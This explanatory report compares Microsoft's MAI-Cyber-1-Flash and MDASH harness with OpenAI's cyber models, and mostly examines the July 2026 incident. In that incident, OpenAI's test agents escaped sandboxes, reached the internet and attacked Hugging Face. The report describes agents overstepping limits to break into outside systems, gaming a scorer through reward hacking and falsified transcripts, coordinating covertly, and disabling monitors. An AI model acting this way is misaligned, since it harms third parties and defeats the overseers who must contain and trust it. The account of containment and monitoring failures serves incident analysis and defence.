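# How Microsoft's launch of MAI-Cyber-1-Flash compares with OpenAI's cyber-model rollout

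## Why was Microsoft's launch compared with OpenAI?

MAI-Cyber-1-Flash is an AI model that Microsoft trained to find and fix security flaws in software. Microsoft released it on 27 July 2026, the same day it announced Project Perception, a platform of AI programs that look for and repair weaknesses in an organisation's computer systems. Six days earlier, OpenAI had admitted that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the TechRadar article *Microsoft introduces its first agent-powered cybersecurity model and Project Perception*, published on 30 July, Amir (2026) asked whether Microsoft could avoid "making the same mistakes OpenAI made".

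### The events of July 2026

The intrusion grew out of a test in early July, when OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers). In each ExploitGym task, a model is given a known flaw in real software and must produce a working attack on it. The models ran as agents, working through their tasks in many steps with tools such as a command line. They ran in sandboxes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a sandbox as an isolated virtual computer that carries out a model's actions and limits their effect on the outside world.

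The agents got out, and the first action recovered from Hugging Face's logs took place at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The agents entered the company's production systems, which serve its users, on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. By then they had carried out about 17,600 recorded actions.

Hugging Face first made the attack public on 16 July, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company wrote that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the entire attack and reached some internal datasets and credentials. It did not know which model powered the agents, and it had reported the attack to law enforcement.

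OpenAI did not initially know the source of the breach either. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates the message to 16 July. On 19 July, an alert inside OpenAI flagged unusual activity and OpenAI began an investigation. The next day, according to Willison, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some of its credentials that the investigation had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

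On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) admitted that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model were the source of the attack, and called the episode "an unprecedented cyber incident". Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* notes that a day earlier the company had described a separate case, in which it paused an unreleased model that had escaped a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

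Microsoft's event in San Francisco followed on Monday 27 July. Google and Cisco had made similar announcements within the previous week, according to Axios' *Microsoft unveils new cyber model, agentic security tools to fight hackers* (2026), so reporters were already covering a series of AI security products when the OpenAI story emerged. On 28 July OpenAI added details of how the models had reached the internet, and Hugging Face published a technical post-mortem the same week. When Amir's article appeared on 30 July, almost four weeks before OpenAI's full report of 26 August, only preliminary accounts were available.

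### Terms

A vulnerability is a weakness in a computer system. An exploit is a tool that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and a patch removes or reduces the vulnerability. These definitions are close to those in Brooklyn College's *Information Security*. The attack on Hugging Face involved all three. The vulnerabilities were two flaws in how the company's servers process datasets that users upload, which let a dataset run its own code on the server. The exploit was the malicious dataset that the agents uploaded, and Hugging Face later patched both flaws. Security specialists call a vulnerability a zero-day if the software's maker does not yet know about it and so has had no time to fix it.

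Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, stresses that a model able to exploit vulnerabilities is much more dangerous than one that can only find them. *ExploitGym* (2026), published in May, measures the ability to exploit them. The best combination of model and tools at the time, built on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, solved 157 of the 898 tasks within a two-hour limit, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120. Both were tested with standard software defences switched off. Microsoft based its launch claims on another benchmark, CyberGym, which tests whether a system can reproduce known vulnerabilities. This can mean only making a program crash, which is well short of taking control of it.

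A model by itself only produces output. The software that gives it tools, divides up the work and checks the results is called a harness. One harness can run many agents and several different models, so a score that a company reports for "its model" may measure the performance of the whole system.

Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add a classifier, a separate program that screens requests and answers, so a refusal can come from either the model or the classifier. In an example from OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), a user asks for an exploit for a published vulnerability. GPT-5.5 with its ordinary settings declines and offers safer help, such as a tool that checks whether a system runs the affected version, but it writes the exploit with the settings OpenAI gives to vetted defenders.

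The request in that example could come from an engineer checking whether a patch works or from a criminal. Capabilities that help both attackers and defenders are called dual-use. Almost all of the dispute over cyber models arises because a model's developer usually cannot tell from the wording of a request whether an attacker or a defender sent it.

### What Microsoft launched

MAI-Cyber-1-Flash runs only inside MDASH, a harness of more than 100 agents that finds, checks and fixes vulnerabilities. *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* (Suleyman and Gallot, 2026) reports that the model handles up to 90% of the tasks and that MDASH sends the hardest ones to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Project Perception, which Microsoft opened for public preview on 3 August, has red agents that search for ways into a customer's systems, blue agents that judge which weaknesses matter, and green agents that make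 repairs.

The role of GPT-5.4 gave reporters a reason for the comparison unrelated to Hugging Face. The Decoder pointed out in the headline of *Microsoft launches its own cybersecurity model MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* that Microsoft still depends on OpenAI for the toughest tasks. Microsoft also invited comparison when Suleyman and Gallot advertised a CyberGym score above those of Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's models. OpenAI was therefore both Microsoft's supplier and its rival in the same announcement. TechRadar also raised the question of safety.

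### TechRadar's argument

Amir first compares how the two companies tested their models. According to the *MAI Cyber 1 Flash Model Card* (2026), a technical summary released with the model, Microsoft ran all its benchmark tests in an environment with no access to the public internet, production systems or outside services. OpenAI's environment had no direct internet access either, but agents could install packages (ready-made software components) through an internal server that fetched them from outside. The agents found a zero-day in that server and used it to reach the internet.

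On paper this favours Microsoft, but it compares Microsoft's description of its own precautions with a known failure at OpenAI. Such descriptions are weak evidence here, because OpenAI called its own environment "highly isolated" in the same post that announced the escape. Willison describes the open route as a common pattern and quotes the ExploitGym paper, which reports a setup that also allowed package installation while blocking other outside addresses. Microsoft claims to have been stricter than this, and if the claim is accurate, the July escape route did not exist in its tests.

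Amir thinks the harder problem begins after testing, when agents start to change customers' live systems. An isolated test environment protects outsiders only while the model stays in it. Project Perception's green agents can't be fully isolated because their job is to repair live systems, and Axios reports that they can both write and deploy patches. The likely harm also differs from what happened in July, when agents went where nobody had sent them. A green agent could do damage inside a system the customer had given it access to, for example by installing a patch that breaks a program the business relies on.

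At launch, Microsoft responded mostly by committing to human oversight. It promises in *Rethinking security for the age of AI* to keep "humans firmly in control". David Weston, its corporate vice president of AI security, told Axios that Microsoft still had to "earn the right" to make the agents more autonomous. Neither statement specifies which changes a person must approve beforehand, and the strength of Amir's objection depends on that.

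The article then discusses attribution, or establishing who is behind an attack. Hugging Face could reconstruct what the agents had done in great detail but could not identify the model. It considered whether the model was a commercial one whose restrictions someone had bypassed, or an open-weight one, which anybody can download and run without the developer's supervision. In fact, OpenAI was running its own models, and it did not recognise them until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

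It is less clear how far this counts against Microsoft. Part of the delay came from weak monitoring at OpenAI. Forlini reports that its systems failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation. A supplier that keeps good records of its agents' actions should be able to recognise them sooner, and Suleyman and Gallot list auditability among the controls in MDASH. However, such records help the supplier, and a victim who sees only the traces on its own servers is no better off than Hugging Face was.

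Amir's last point is that restricting access can harm defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked its requests, so it turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. Amir says a defender went without help from the leading American models. That is probably right, though Hugging Face did not name the providers, and Willison made clear he was guessing when he suggested Anthropic and OpenAI. Hugging Face also wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Microsoft also limits its model to selected MDASH customers whom it has reviewed and approved, so a company under attack could not simply start using it.

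This is slightly at odds with the rest of the article, in which strict safeguards also blocked a defender. Stricter isolation might have contained OpenAI's agents, but a company could follow Amir's advice on testing exactly without easing the access problem.

### An internal test and a product release

The "mistakes" in the headline mainly concern an internal test, not the release of a security product. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran them with reduced refusals and without the classifiers that screen customers' requests. The unreleased model was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell, and the company deactivated it after the incident. No customer had asked for the attack or taken part in it. OpenAI said in its August account that the events had not affected its customers' data or how its products worked.

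OpenAI's release of cyber models to customers is a separate and earlier matter. On 7 May 2026, it began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders of critical infrastructure. The preview was part of Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme in which OpenAI's models refuse fewer requests from defenders it has vetted. Such a programme can fail if an approved user misuses the model or a legitimate defender is denied access. A sandbox leak during an experiment is a different kind of failure, and can happen even at a company that vets its customers well.

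The July test is relevant to OpenAI's rollout because one of the models in it, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also released publicly. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced one of the exploits and copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset, although the research prototype drove the main attack. Customers get GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards that were removed for the test, but the underlying abilities are the same, so the incident is some evidence of what a released model could do if those safeguards failed. After the attack, OpenAI also admitted Hugging Face to the Trusted Access for Cyber programme.

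A like-for-like comparison therefore has to pair the July test with Microsoft's own pre-release testing, and Trusted Access for Cyber with the approval process for MDASH customers. Project Perception's green agents fit neither pairing. Their nearest equivalent in OpenAI's May announcement is Codex Security, a tool that looks for vulnerabilities in a customer's code and proposes patches for a person to review.

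## How does Microsoft's system work, and how much of it depends on OpenAI?

Microsoft announced the MDASH harness on 12 May 2026, when it ran on models already on general sale. The announcement, *Defense at AI speed* (2026), played down the choice of model: "The model is one input. The system is the product." Eleven weeks later, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash took over most of the routine work, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 kept the hardest tasks.

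### The model and its ancestry

MAI-Cyber-1-Flash takes in text and produces text. According to Microsoft's model card, it has 137 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), of which about 5 billion are active at a time, a design called a sparse mixture of experts. An ordinary language model uses every parameter to process every token, which is a word or a piece of one. A mixture-of-experts layer instead contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a small component selects a few of them for each token. Training determines what each expert handles, which may not match any subject a person would recognise.

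The model is cheaper to run than its full size suggests because the amount of computation depends mostly on the active parameters. It needs roughly as much computation as an ordinary model with 5 billion parameters, under 4% of its full size, but it still needs enough memory for all 137 billion. Microsoft's description of it as "a 5B parameter model" is a fair guide to its running costs but not to its size.

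The model can process 256,000 tokens at once, or about 25,000 lines of code, roughly assuming ten tokens per line. Windows is far larger, so the harness has to select which parts of the code to give the model.

Microsoft made MAI-Cyber-1-Flash by further training MAI-Code-1-Flash, a coding model it released on 2 June for its programming assistant, GitHub Copilot. Microsoft's *MAI Code 1 Flash Model Card* (2026) lists the same parameter count and context length as MAI-Cyber-1-Flash has, so the security model inherited the coding model's basic design. MAI-Code-1-Flash derives from MAI-Thinking-1, which WinCentral describes as Microsoft's flagship reasoning model.

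Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026) explains what each generation added. For the coding model, Microsoft increased the share of source code and of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase. For the security model, it added practice at MDASH's tasks, such as scanning a codebase, writing an input that triggers a flaw, and patching. Part of this was reinforcement learning on running software, in which the model attempts a task, the program executes, and the outcome determines which behaviour the training strengthens. Taesoo Kim, who leads the Microsoft lab behind this research, adds in Microsoft's *From research to reality* that his team supplied data from earlier scans of internal projects. MDASH presumably ran on other companies' models during many of those scans, so some of the data would record those models' work.

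OpenAI's models also helped to prepare the training data. Microsoft used GPT-4o and GPT-5, among others, to label data, rate its quality and write plain-language descriptions of public code. Yet Microsoft says in *Introducing MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026) that it trained the parent model "without distillation from third-party models". Distillation means training one model to imitate another's outputs, so sorting and labelling data would not normally count. The descriptions of code are closer to distillation, because Microsoft lists them under synthetic training data, which suggests that the model learned from at least some text that OpenAI's models had written. The finished model can run without OpenAI, but MDASH still relies on GPT-5.4 every time it scans something difficult.

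### From source code to a proposed patch

One of the 16 Windows flaws that Microsoft's engineers found with MDASH in the spring was in IKEEXT, the service that negotiates keys for encrypted connections such as VPNs. When a message arrived in fragments, the service copied a record that described it. The copy pointed to the same block of memory as the original, and during clean-up the service released that block once for each record. Releasing memory twice can corrupt it, and an attacker could trigger the double release with two network packets and no password. The service runs with some of the highest privileges in Windows, so a successful attacker could have taken over the machine.

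The relevant code was in six files, and the mistake was not visible in any one of them. Microsoft has not published a log of how MDASH handled this flaw, but it describes the stages that any code goes through.

MDASH first prepares the code by building an index, studying past changes and working out where data from outsiders can enter. Conventional analysis tools do some of this, for example by mapping which functions call which. Kim says these tools are much faster and cheaper than a language model reading every line.

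Auditor agents then scan the code. Most have instructions to look for only one type of flaw, because Kim's team found that a long list distracts the model. A general-purpose agent works alongside them and catches more than half of all the bugs, although these tend to be shallow. The best evidence for the IKEEXT flaw was a correct version of the same operation elsewhere in the code. An auditor had to notice that the flawed version was missing a step.

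Other agents dispute each finding. Kim describes one that plays the software's developer and objects that the behaviour is intended, and another that plays an exploit writer and argues that it is dangerous. Kim's team based the idea on experience with developers, who often answer a bug report by saying that they documented the behaviour. The agents settle disagreements by something like a majority vote. If they can't agree, MDASH marks the finding as less certain and spends more effort checking it later. It also merges reports of the same flaw.

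In the last stage described in the May post, an agent proves that a flaw exists by building an input that triggers it and running the program on that input. If the target is a PDF reader, the proof is a PDF file that crashes it, which a developer can open to check. This rules out many plausible but wrong reports. A crash is not yet an exploit, though, and Kim said in July that the team was still working on generating exploits automatically.

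The May post describes no separate stage for patching, but Kim says that MDASH proposes fixes, and Microsoft includes patching among the small model's jobs. According to Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* (2026), published in June, a confirmed finding appears as an alert in GitHub, next to the code under review, or as a work item in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's tool for managing software projects. The fix then goes through the same review as any other change.

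It is less clear how thoroughly MDASH tests its own patches. According to CBINEWS's *微软AI安全新方案* (2026), a Chinese report on the launch, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said that the small model also confirms that fixes work. Kim said the team still wanted to build a stricter check, in which MDASH would attack the patched program with an exploit it had generated. Both accounts can be true, since it is much easier to confirm that a program no longer crashes on one file than to show that nobody can get around the patch.

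In June, Microsoft also examined the 52 CyberGym tasks that MDASH had failed. The scan missed the flaw in 8, the debating agents wrongly rejected it in 10, and the proving agents failed to produce a working input in the other 34. Some targets accept only complicated file formats such as fonts or video, and an input must be valid to reach the faulty code.

One of the rejected findings shows how much model quality can matter even before the proof. The auditors had found the right flaw but described it only as a risk "if any destructor or cleanup code attempts to free" the memory. The debating agents found no way for that to happen. When Microsoft repeated the scan with newer models, GPT-5.5 named the exact line and function that released the memory.

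### How much work goes to GPT-5.4

Microsoft designed MDASH to use a panel of models. In the May version, a leading model did the heavy reasoning, cheaper models handled much of the debate, and another leading model gave an independent second opinion. Since July, Microsoft has advertised a combination with MAI-Cyber-1-Flash as the cheap model and GPT-5.4 as the expensive one.

Microsoft has not explained how MDASH identifies tasks that are hard enough to need GPT-5.4. It could assign a model to each type of agent in advance, or try the small model first and send GPT-5.4 whatever the small model fails to solve. The second method adapts better to unfamiliar code, but it would mean paying to run some tasks on both models.

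Microsoft has given three figures for the small model's share.

| Figure | Where it comes from | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Model card, Microsoft | Existing models in MDASH that the small model replaced |
| Up to 90% | Launch announcement, Suleyman and Gallot | Tasks the small model can handle |
| Roughly 95% | David Weston, to Axios | The "work" done by MDASH, with no unit given |

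The 80% figure is the hardest to interpret. The announcement names three OpenAI models in the previous version of MDASH: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex. If MDASH used no other models, replacing two of the three would be 67%, so Microsoft can't have been counting distinct models. It may have counted the places where an agent calls a model.

"Up to 90%" is a maximum, and the true share is presumably lower when the code is difficult. Weston's 95% could be a looser version of the same estimate, or it could refer to the amount of text processed, which would be higher than the share of tasks if routine scanning involves a lot of reading. The three figures don't contradict each other, but averaging them or treating them as a range would make no sense.

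They also don't show how much the results depend on GPT-5.4. If it took ten tasks to get from suspecting a flaw to proving it, and MDASH sent only the last one to GPT-5.4, the small model would do 90% of the tasks. But MDASH would still be unable to prove any flaws without OpenAI's model.

Some evidence suggests that the real division is a little like this. Proof was the weakest stage in June, and the model card's summary of what the small model can cover lists discovery, validation, triage and patching but not proof. The model also scored zero in all three categories of ExploitGym when Microsoft tested it alone with a simple harness. However, MDASH needs only a crash as proof, and Microsoft trained the model to write inputs that trigger flaws, so it may well be able to prove the easier ones.

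Neither the announcement nor the model card gives a score for MDASH running with MAI-Cyber-1-Flash and no OpenAI model. Such a score would settle how much the system depends on OpenAI.

### Does the system halve the cost?

AI security scanning processes a lot of text. Kim's previous team, which won a US government competition for automated bug-finding, used more than 100 billion tokens on one OpenAI model alone. Weston told Axios that Microsoft built a small model to make it cheaper to scan large codebases. Lower cost appears to be the model's main contribution, since MDASH had already scored slightly higher on CyberGym in June without it.

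Microsoft describes the saving in two ways. On its product page, *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash*, it promises "comparable performance at 50% of the cost of leading models", which sounds like a comparison with rivals. Suleyman and Gallot use similar words at the top of their announcement but later specify that they compared the new system with Microsoft's previous best version of MDASH, which used the three OpenAI models. This narrower claim is the one that can be examined.

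Suppose a task costs 1 on the large model and 0.1 on the small one. These are illustrative prices, not Microsoft's. If every task used to go to the large model and 90% now go to the small one, the average cost falls from 1 to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19. That is an 81% saving, well above what Microsoft claims.

The claimed saving is lower partly because the old system already used cheaper models. If it sent 80% of its tasks to models that cost a quarter as much as the large one, its average cost was 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.40 times the large model's. A fall from 0.40 to 0.19 is a saving of about 53%. The table repeats the calculation as if each of Microsoft's three figures were a share of tasks.

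| Tasks sent to the small model | New average cost | Saving if every task used the large model before | Saving if the old system was mixed | GPT-5.4's share of the new bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.28 | 72% | 30% | 71% |
| 90% | 0.19 | 81% | 53% | 53% |
| 95% | 0.145 | 86% | 64% | 34% |

So a saving of 50% is plausible, but it depends heavily on the share of tasks GPT-5.4 handles, which Microsoft has left vague. The last column is relevant to Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI because, at these prices, more than half of the money would still go on GPT-5.4 even if it handled only one task in ten.

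The example assumes that all tasks are equally long, which favors the new system. If each hard task takes three times as much text as an easy one, the new system costs 0.39, compared with 1.2 for a system that uses only the large model. The saving drops from 81% to about 68%, and GPT-5.4's share of the bill rises to 77%.

Checking the real figure would require the number of tasks each model handled before and after the change, the tokens they used and their price. Microsoft's announcement includes none of these, and no promise that customers will pay half as much. TrustList's *MAI Cyber 2 Flash* (2026), a software directory entry, notes that Microsoft's cost figures for the model's successor are the costs of running an evaluation, not customers' bills. The same may be true of the July figure.

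### Comparing Microsoft with OpenAI

The Decoder pointed out that MDASH relies on GPT-5.4, so when Microsoft's chart places MDASH above GPT-5.5-Cyber, both sides of the comparison use an OpenAI model. The result is evidence that Microsoft built a good harness and chose a sensible mix of models, but not that it trains better security models than OpenAI does. MAI-Cyber-1-Flash's standalone results also give little support for that claim.

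Microsoft's system may depend more on having some powerful model than on having OpenAI's in particular. Microsoft (2026) said at its Build conference in June that using several models would "minimize dependency on any specific model", and its developers say that testing a new one takes one configuration change. They tried this on the 52 failed CyberGym tasks, with newer OpenAI models doing the scanning. MDASH solved 19 of them when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proofs, 21 with GPT-5.5 and 23 with GPT-5.5-Cyber. These differences are small, and Microsoft warns against ranking the models on so few cases. Claude was a workable substitute at least at the proving stage, though replacing GPT-5.4 with it would make Microsoft dependent on Anthropic instead.

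Microsoft's safety tests of MAI-Cyber-1-Flash cover only part of MDASH. They don't cover GPT-5.4, which handles the system's most difficult work. Microsoft can control which tools GPT-5.4 gets and what it can access, but OpenAI trained it. GPT-5.4 was not one of the two models that OpenAI named as the source of the attack on Hugging Face.

MDASH already depends less on OpenAI than it did before 27 July, when the best version Microsoft offered used three OpenAI models. After the launch, it needed one. On 17 November, Microsoft announced MAI Cyber 2 Flash and, in *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026), compared it directly with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to TrustList, MAI Cyber 2 Flash will automatically replace the current Microsoft model for eligible MDASH customers from mid-December, and it can take in a million tokens at once, about four times as many as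 the current one. That should allow it to follow a flaw through more files without help. However, the switch replaces one Microsoft model with another, so it doesn't by itself remove OpenAI from the hardest tasks.

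## What went wrong in OpenAI's tests?

Four things went wrong. The test environment had a way out, the agents tried to cheat, OpenAI staff didn't act on warning signs that began in May, and Hugging Face couldn't tell whose agents were attacking it. OpenAI's first post, on 21 July, dealt mostly with the escape and the cheating. OpenAI corrected parts of that post on 28 July and covered most of the rest on 26 August in a summary and a technical report.

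### What OpenAI was testing

OpenAI runs ExploitGym before releasing a model to help decide which safeguards the model needs. It reduced the refusals because a model that declines to write exploits would score badly even if it were very good at writing them. OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, according to its technical report.

On 8 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. OpenAI let the three investigate on its premises for six days.

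Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but the research prototype caused most of the damage. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, report that 95% of the agents ran on the prototype. OpenAI first described it as "an even more capable pre-release model", which made it sound like the company's next product, and corrected this a week later. The prototype is similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents.

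OpenAI also said on 28 July that no model planned for release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face, but that assurance covers only that attack. The technical report describes a third model, from the same family as OpenAI's then forthcoming Astra, whose agents gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own research systems on 19 July. OpenAI says this model's late-stage training differed from Astra's, and it treats the episode as separate from the Hugging Face attack.

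### Containment

Before the attack, OpenAI already had evidence that the package service, the sandboxes' one link to the outside world, was a risk. It could not have patched the zero-day in the service, because the flaw was unknown, but agents had already reached the internet through the service in late May, and by early July their activity had knocked it out altogether. OpenAI rebuilt the service, tightened access to it and resumed testing, but the agents were back on the internet almost at once. OpenAI had fixed the flaws it knew about and kept the link. After the attack, it removed the service from the sandboxes completely. It could presumably have done so in early July, though this would have slowed research.

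OpenAI had also meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. Wijk and colleagues counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the agents' improvised message board by 13 July. Agents shared discoveries, divided up the work and risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help others. The investigators think the agents together achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have, which would have made them harder to contain as a group than separately.

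### The agents' conduct

OpenAI's first post said the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the test solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that most of those involved were mainly looking for clues about how the scoring program worked. To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent must submit a secret piece of text called a flag. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags, but they had concluded from the published ExploitGym paper that the program would also check how they obtained them.

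The version that OpenAI was using made no such check. OpenAI concludes that the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

Researchers call this kind of behaviour reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing the task as its developers intended. Many of the tasks may have been impossible to do properly. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was almost 50 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer OpenAI let them reason, the more likely they were to join the board.

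Training had probably made this worse. OpenAI found cases where agents were rewarded for cheating during training, which strengthens the behaviour. During a training run that contributed to the prototype, agents also began to probe off-limits systems more often and to engage more often in the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication.

The attack did not require any hostility towards Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's post-mortem, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Still, the agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% quickly joined in and a few refused. One agent paused over running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then continued after another agent, which had no authority to approve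 anything, wrote "GO". A better sandbox would make this behaviour less dangerous, but the agent would still treat such a message as permission.

### Monitoring

OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and noticed agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June, an automated alert led the security staff on duty to an ExploitGym run in which agents were doing the same thing. The staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the package service. But the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, and testing resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had set up a new board.

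OpenAI presents this partly as a failure to pass information on, which fits what happened in May. It fits 27 June less well, because the people who received that alert connected it to the right test and the right behaviour, but misjudged the danger and let the test continue. Better communication would have helped on 5 July only if the recipients had taken the information more seriously than their colleagues had the week before.

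OpenAI also had monitors that might have caught the agents, but it did not run them on the July tests. These monitors scan a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and OpenAI already used them on many of its models. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitoring after learning how this incident happened.

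Monitoring also depends on accurate records. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, Wijk and colleagues found small parts that agents had falsified, apparently to fool the automated scorer rather than human reviewers. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. The two findings may concern different copies of the records, but this isn't clear from either report.

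The evidence about what the agents did is stronger than the evidence about what OpenAI's staff did. The outside investigators received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and took no payment. But their agreement with OpenAI covered only 26 June to 13 July and excluded the company's own investigation and planned remedies, so the account of the missed warnings comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Jackson and Ford also object that three people had six days to examine an enormous amount of material, had no access to the prototype, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, for much of the analysis.

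### Attribution

Hugging Face knew within days that AI agents had attacked it, but it didn't learn they were OpenAI's until OpenAI told it on 20 July. According to the technical report, the alert of 19 July concerned activity inside OpenAI's own systems, and at first nobody at the company saw a link with Hugging Face. Early coverage gave OpenAI too much credit. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had detected the attack on Hugging Face and contacted the company to disclose it.

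Besides the matching credentials that revealed the connection on 20 July, Hugging Face had found another clue during its investigation, the network name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI doesn't say in its account when Hugging Face found the name or whether anyone there recognised it.

Hugging Face had contained the attack by then, so the delay did not prolong the intrusion. But it left the company unable to know for a week whether a criminal group still held its credentials and might come back. Hugging Face learned the answer only because agents from the same series of tests had gone on to attack OpenAI and set off an alarm.

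### What the attack did to Hugging Face

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to the technical report. They also obtained credentials for the company's databases, cloud services and internal messaging. They altered one private repository and proposed a change to its code, but the proposal was closed without reaching any released software.

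When Hugging Face disclosed the incident on 16 July, it was still checking whether the agents had reached customers' data. It later confirmed that they had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI's statement that the incident did not affect customer data refers to OpenAI's own customers.

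Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. Tampering could have made the damage much worse, because many developers download and run models from Hugging Face, so an attacker who altered a popular one could reach many of them at once.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to provide $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences and to release full details for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI's technical report provides much of the detail he requested.

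On 28 July, OpenAI said that during the Hugging Face incident its models had also entered four accounts on four other services, using exposed credentials. California later alleged that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure the state attributes to OpenAI itself (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). Xinhua adds that OpenAI had made 27 of these incidents public. The count covers all of OpenAI's testing and doesn't show how serious each case was, so it doesn't contradict the company's July statement that it had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face attack.

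### What OpenAI changed

In the days after the discovery, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and shut down the prototype's model family. It also paused part of the training of its newest models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

The longer-term plan addresses most of the failures separately:

| Failure | OpenAI's remedy |
|---|---|
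| Containment | Stronger sandboxes, two independent layers of network isolation, and no direct or indirect internet access for high-risk tests |
| Conduct | Training that rewards agents for stopping or asking when a task is broken, and teaches them to distrust unauthorised instructions |
| Monitoring | Chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools |
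| Response to alerts | Clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it |

For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If that rule had been in place on 27 June and OpenAI had classed the alert as that severe, anyone who wanted to continue would have had to show that it was false.

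Attribution is not one of the four areas in the plan.

Researchers told Axios that better controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. This weakens the case for relying heavily on monitors.

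### Would the safeguards in OpenAI's products have stopped the attack?

OpenAI's main defence is that customers don't get its models in the form it tested. Besides classifiers, its products give the model standing instructions to stay within its task. Customers who use Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, can also have a second model review risky actions before the first one carries them out.

OpenAI tested some of these protections after the incident. The models' tendency to attack systems outside their task fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and harness from OpenAI's products. The reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the July runs that OpenAI checked.

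This is a reasonable answer to a customer who worries that GPT-5.6 Sol will attack another company while fixing a bug, but it is less reassuring about large deployments. If the same reduction applied to the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, about seven would still have attacked. The number could be lower, because most agents joined an attack that others had started, or higher, because an agent that finds a way in can share it. OpenAI describes these experiments as preliminary, and no outside group has reported repeating them.

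The defence also has little bearing on the next internal test. OpenAI will still need to measure what its models can do without refusals, so it will keep running them in their most dangerous condition and has to make those tests safe by other means. OpenAI also relaxes some of its products' safeguards for vetted defenders in Trusted Access for Cyber.

### Lawsuits and regulators

A public-interest law group sued OpenAI on 29 September, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group wants a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. OpenAI says the case has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

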